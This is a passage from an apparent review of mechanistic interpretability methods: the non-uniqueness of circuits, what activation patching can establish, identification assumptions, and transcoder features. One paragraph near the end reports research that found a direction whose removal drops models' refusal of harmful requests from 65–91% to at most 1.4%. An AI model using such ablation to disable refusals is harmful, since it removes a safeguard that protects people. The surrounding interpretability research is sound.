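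The first way is to find the circuits and then interpret them. They listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. Then they looked for logic gates that matched the activity of each circuit's neurons. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", but AND if we count only values above 0.7. Such choices multiply from layer to layer, so the circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

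The second way starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to do this for two of the 56 XOR formulas that the network was deep enough to implement. They found 159 perfect mappings between the formulas and the network, with at least one for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, because the search skipped the densest circuits. The number fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, up to about four, so adding tasks seems to reduce the number of alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but they think that anyone who expects this should explain why.

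Multiple circuits are less of a problem for Craver's criterion than multiple interpretations. The criterion tests one part at a time in the intact network, so it would give one result for each of the six hidden neurons, however many circuits compute XOR by themselves. But the result would be the same whether we interpret a neuron as computing AND or OR, since both interpretations describe the same neuron with the same activity, so we could know which neurons belong to the mechanism without knowing what they compute.

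### Nearly separate circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar surplus in GPT-2. They searched for circuits that perform the indirect-object task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised each search for reusing connections from earlier searches. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name on every prompt but shared only 96 connections. Twenty searches produced circuits with an average accuracy above 99% and only 11 connections in common. Without the penalty, the circuits still had only 20 connections in common.

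Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose three heads respond to the prompt and each adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", while a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. The intact network prefers "Mary" by 1.5. Any two heads are enough to keep the preference for "Mary", since 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, but one is not. A search for the smallest circuit can return any of three pairs, and no head is in all three. Yet the network has one mechanism, in which all three heads contribute equally on every run. If we measure the size of the preference, each head passes both of Craver's tests.

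Chen, Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks with many roughly additive contributions. They conclude that GPT-2 has many competing mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. The example with three heads supports the more modest conclusion that the circuits are samples from one larger mechanism.

Some of the circuits may not reflect how the network works on real prompts. The smallest has three connections, from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On its own, it gives the right answer 86.7% of the time. This is odd because 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which normally works against the right answer. A likely explanation is that the circuit supplies nothing to the head's queries and keys, so the head attends about equally to every word. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and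 "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to would lower "John" more. The circuit would then get the answer by counting names, with an attention pattern that the head doesn't have on real prompts, so MIE's Matching condition would reject it.

The choice of phenomenon also affects how much the circuits vary. Another search method learns which connections to keep. The lowest overlap between two circuits it found was 6.4% when the circuits only had to choose between the two names, and 34.0% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every word.

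The same pattern appears on the smaller scale of neurons. The company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires. For each two-step question in a set, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a smaller model and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activity of the neurons in each subset with their activity on the first step alone. On questions where replacing all 12 reversed the model's preference, there were often two subsets with no neuron in common that could each reverse it alone. This happened on 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

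The neurons' effects were largely additive, so the same arithmetic as for the three heads should apply. Overturning a small lead takes fewer neurons, which leaves more neurons that could form separate groups. Yavuz found separate groups on 13 of the 15 questions where the model's initial lead was below 4 logits, and on 4 of the 13 where it was larger. The cut-off of 4 was chosen after some of the results had been seen, which makes the exact contrast less reliable.

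Different circuits can also do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a sequence, and varied how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a difference in function, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The method did find circuits with different functions in those models.

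They suggest running a search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. This gives a stable circuit but is a poor test of membership. If ten heads each added 1 in the earlier example, any two would still be enough. Each head would appear in only a fifth of the smallest circuits, so the rule would discard all ten. It is safer to collect every head that any run selects, then test each one in the intact network.

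### What interventions can establish

Successful patching shows that changing some heads changes the answer on the prompts tested. Calling those heads "the mechanism" is a stronger claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish two further claims, that the answer would have been different without these heads and that no other set of heads would work. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported.

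They treat the claim that the heads were necessary as especially hard to support because it concerns what would have happened on a particular run without them. A researcher can rerun the same prompt without the heads, but first has to decide what to hold fixed, because freezing the backup heads gives a different result from letting them respond. No number of successful patches on one set of heads can show that the set is unique.

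Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the available experiments cannot distinguish. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how much evidence a claim needs. Let D\* be the average information that one intervention, under the best experimental plan, provides against the nearest alternative on which the claim is false. Establishing the claim with an error probability of at most α then takes, on average, at least

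ln(1/α) / D\*

interventions. For α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.01, that is about 300. If some alternative would give the same results in every permitted experiment, D\* is 0 and no amount of data is enough.

The number of interventions needed also depends on the form of the claim. Showing that "some set of at most three heads can switch the answer" requires finding one such set, while showing that "no smaller set can" requires ruling out every smaller one. In seven language models, He and colleagues established 220 of 223 claims of the first kind, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. They established all 118 claims of the second kind, which took about 1,000 interventions to cover all of a model's single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 to cover all its pairs. The usual shortcut of estimating success rates on a batch of prompts and reading off the answer did worse. With 100 prompts,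 it accepted claims 38% of the time when they were false by half a percentage point.

Sometimes the smallest set is unique. On the indirect-object task, switching GPT-2 small's answer on more than 90% of prompt pairs took three heads. In each of five models with the same architecture but different random seeds, only one of the more than 10,000 possible pairs of heads was enough.

Even when only one smallest set of components passes the test, that set is not the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads, many of which work by passing information to later heads. Replacing the outputs of the last few heads switches the answer whatever the earlier heads do, but on an ordinary run the later heads still depend on the earlier ones.

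In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state the assumptions they rely on when they infer a mechanism from a result. For activation patching they list three: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the measure captures the behaviour in question. They would also require researchers to test at least one assumption or say what result would count against it.

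In an audit of ten papers, none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three more did so with caveats. None of the 30 papers in a second audit had a section on assumptions either, but this means little because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, where no such section could appear. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

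The first audit is better evidence, though it had a single coder and a hand-picked sample. It also shows that a paper may have run a test even if it has no section on it. Lin and Liu fault the indirect-object study for not stating that its circuit covers every pathway, but Wang and colleagues did test for this, which they called completeness, and reported that the circuit failed in the worst cases.

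### Heads, neurons, directions and learned features

Researchers also have to decide what kind of part to test. Joshi and colleagues note that "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction in the network's activity, an element of a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit. These candidates differ in what determines their boundaries.

| Candidate part | What sets its boundary | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
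| Attention head | The network's architecture | It may do different things on different prompts. |
| Neuron | The network's architecture | It may respond to several unrelated things. |
| Direction | A researcher's choice or a search | Any mixture of neurons qualifies. |
| Learned feature | The training of a second network | The original network has no such unit. |

Heads and neurons trivially meet Craver's first condition, that X be part of S. But a neuron that responds to both names and dates outputs a single number, so raising that number strengthens both signals. If the answer changes, the neuron matters, but we can't tell from the experiment which signal changed it. Patching between prompts that differ only in the name would narrow this down.

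Directions meet the condition too easily. If every weighted mixture of neurons counts as a part, then so does the mixture of a disconnected neuron and a dormant one that Makelov and colleagues used to produce a misleading patching result.

Learned features have the opposite problem, and attribution graphs show why. These graphs trace the steps by which a model reaches an answer on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, the work that introduced them, replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate their outputs using units that are easier to interpret. For a single MLP and the simplest kind of transcoder,

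MLP(x) = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + e(x),

where fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is the fixed vector that the feature writes, and e(x) is the error, meaning whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. In the open-source library *circuit-tracer*, the graph connects active features, input tokens and errors according to their direct effects on one another and on the logits. A user can then set a feature to another value and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

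The original MLP computes the activity of its own neurons and never computes f₁(x) as a separate quantity. Training makes the transcoder's total output similar to the MLP's. If "feature" means the transcoder's unit, the feature is not part of the original model and fails Craver's first condition, however well the graph predicts the answer.

"Feature" could instead mean the pattern in the original model's activity that the unit tracks. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal activity that carries information, from its content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Only a vehicle can be part of a mechanism. A pattern of activity meets the first condition because it lies within the original model, but researchers then have to run the other two tests on that model rather than on its replacement.

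In the bottom-up test, a researcher raises f₁ from 2 to 3 by adding d₁ to the real MLP's output. This is the same operation as steering, and it bypasses the MLP's neurons. If the answer changes, later components respond to d₁, but the MLP may not normally produce d₁ as a distinct contribution. The researcher can check whether it does by changing the prompt so that f₁ rises while the other features stay nearly constant, then measuring whether the real MLP's output moves along d₁ by the predicted amount.

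The error term, e(x), limits what a graph can establish. If much of the effect on the answer passes through e(x), the features don't explain that part. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

### Whether there is one correct way to divide a network

Researchers who train such dictionaries of features choose how many features to allow, and that choice changes what they find. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones, and there is no principled way to say which version is right. Many researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is a single correct set of parts to find, which they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real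 parts of an animal. On their view, researchers should likewise judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

The comparison with biology works well when one set of parts nests inside another, as cells do in organs. For example, a feature for names and narrower features for men's and women's names can all be parts, at different levels. The comparison works less well when two decompositions cut across each other. Leask and colleagues, whose study Lin and Liu discuss, found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one, and that features in the larger dictionary could break down into combinations of features from the smaller one, the reverse of what we would expect from nesting. Williams and colleagues allow for cross-cutting models that serve different aims,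 but two dictionaries trained on the same activity for the same purpose may also disagree.

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that several incompatible explanations are acceptable if each predicts and controls the network's behaviour. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If a unique explanation is needed, they doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would provide it, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all the network's states and justify every omission.

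Controlling a model's behavior often doesn't require a claim about its real parts. He et al. looked for a direction whose removal would stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and needed only 120 to 200 interventions per model to show that one existed. The models refused between 65% and 91% of such requests before the direction was removed and at most 1.4% afterward. Someone who only wants that result on similar requests doesn't need to know whether the direction is a component. In 2025, Neel Nanda et al. argued for a pragmatic approach to interpretability research as a whole. As Joshi et al. describe it, researchers should judge progress by results on test tasks chosen to serve an ultimate goal.

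Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test carries over to new situations only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail elsewhere. Usefulness also can't settle every factual dispute. Méloux and colleagues think clarifying the goals resolved the argument over Makelov and colleagues' illusion, because the patch did predict and control the answer. But the two sides also disagreed about whether the MLP normally carries the signal, and a successful patch doesn't show whether it does.

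A moderate realism is still possible. Joshi and colleagues suggest that we discover the structure shared by all the descriptions our experiments can't distinguish. Suppose two transcoders divide an MLP's contribution to "Mary" into different features, but the features add up to the same vector on the same prompts, and removing that vector has the same effect. The total is then a finding about the network, while the division into features may reflect how each transcoder was trained. Researchers could test this by training several transcoders with different seeds and sizes, and treating a feature as a candidate component only if most of them recover it, either as a single feature or as a stable group of features. Heads and neurons don't need this check because the architecture fixes their boundaries, although there may still be more than one way to interpret what they compute.
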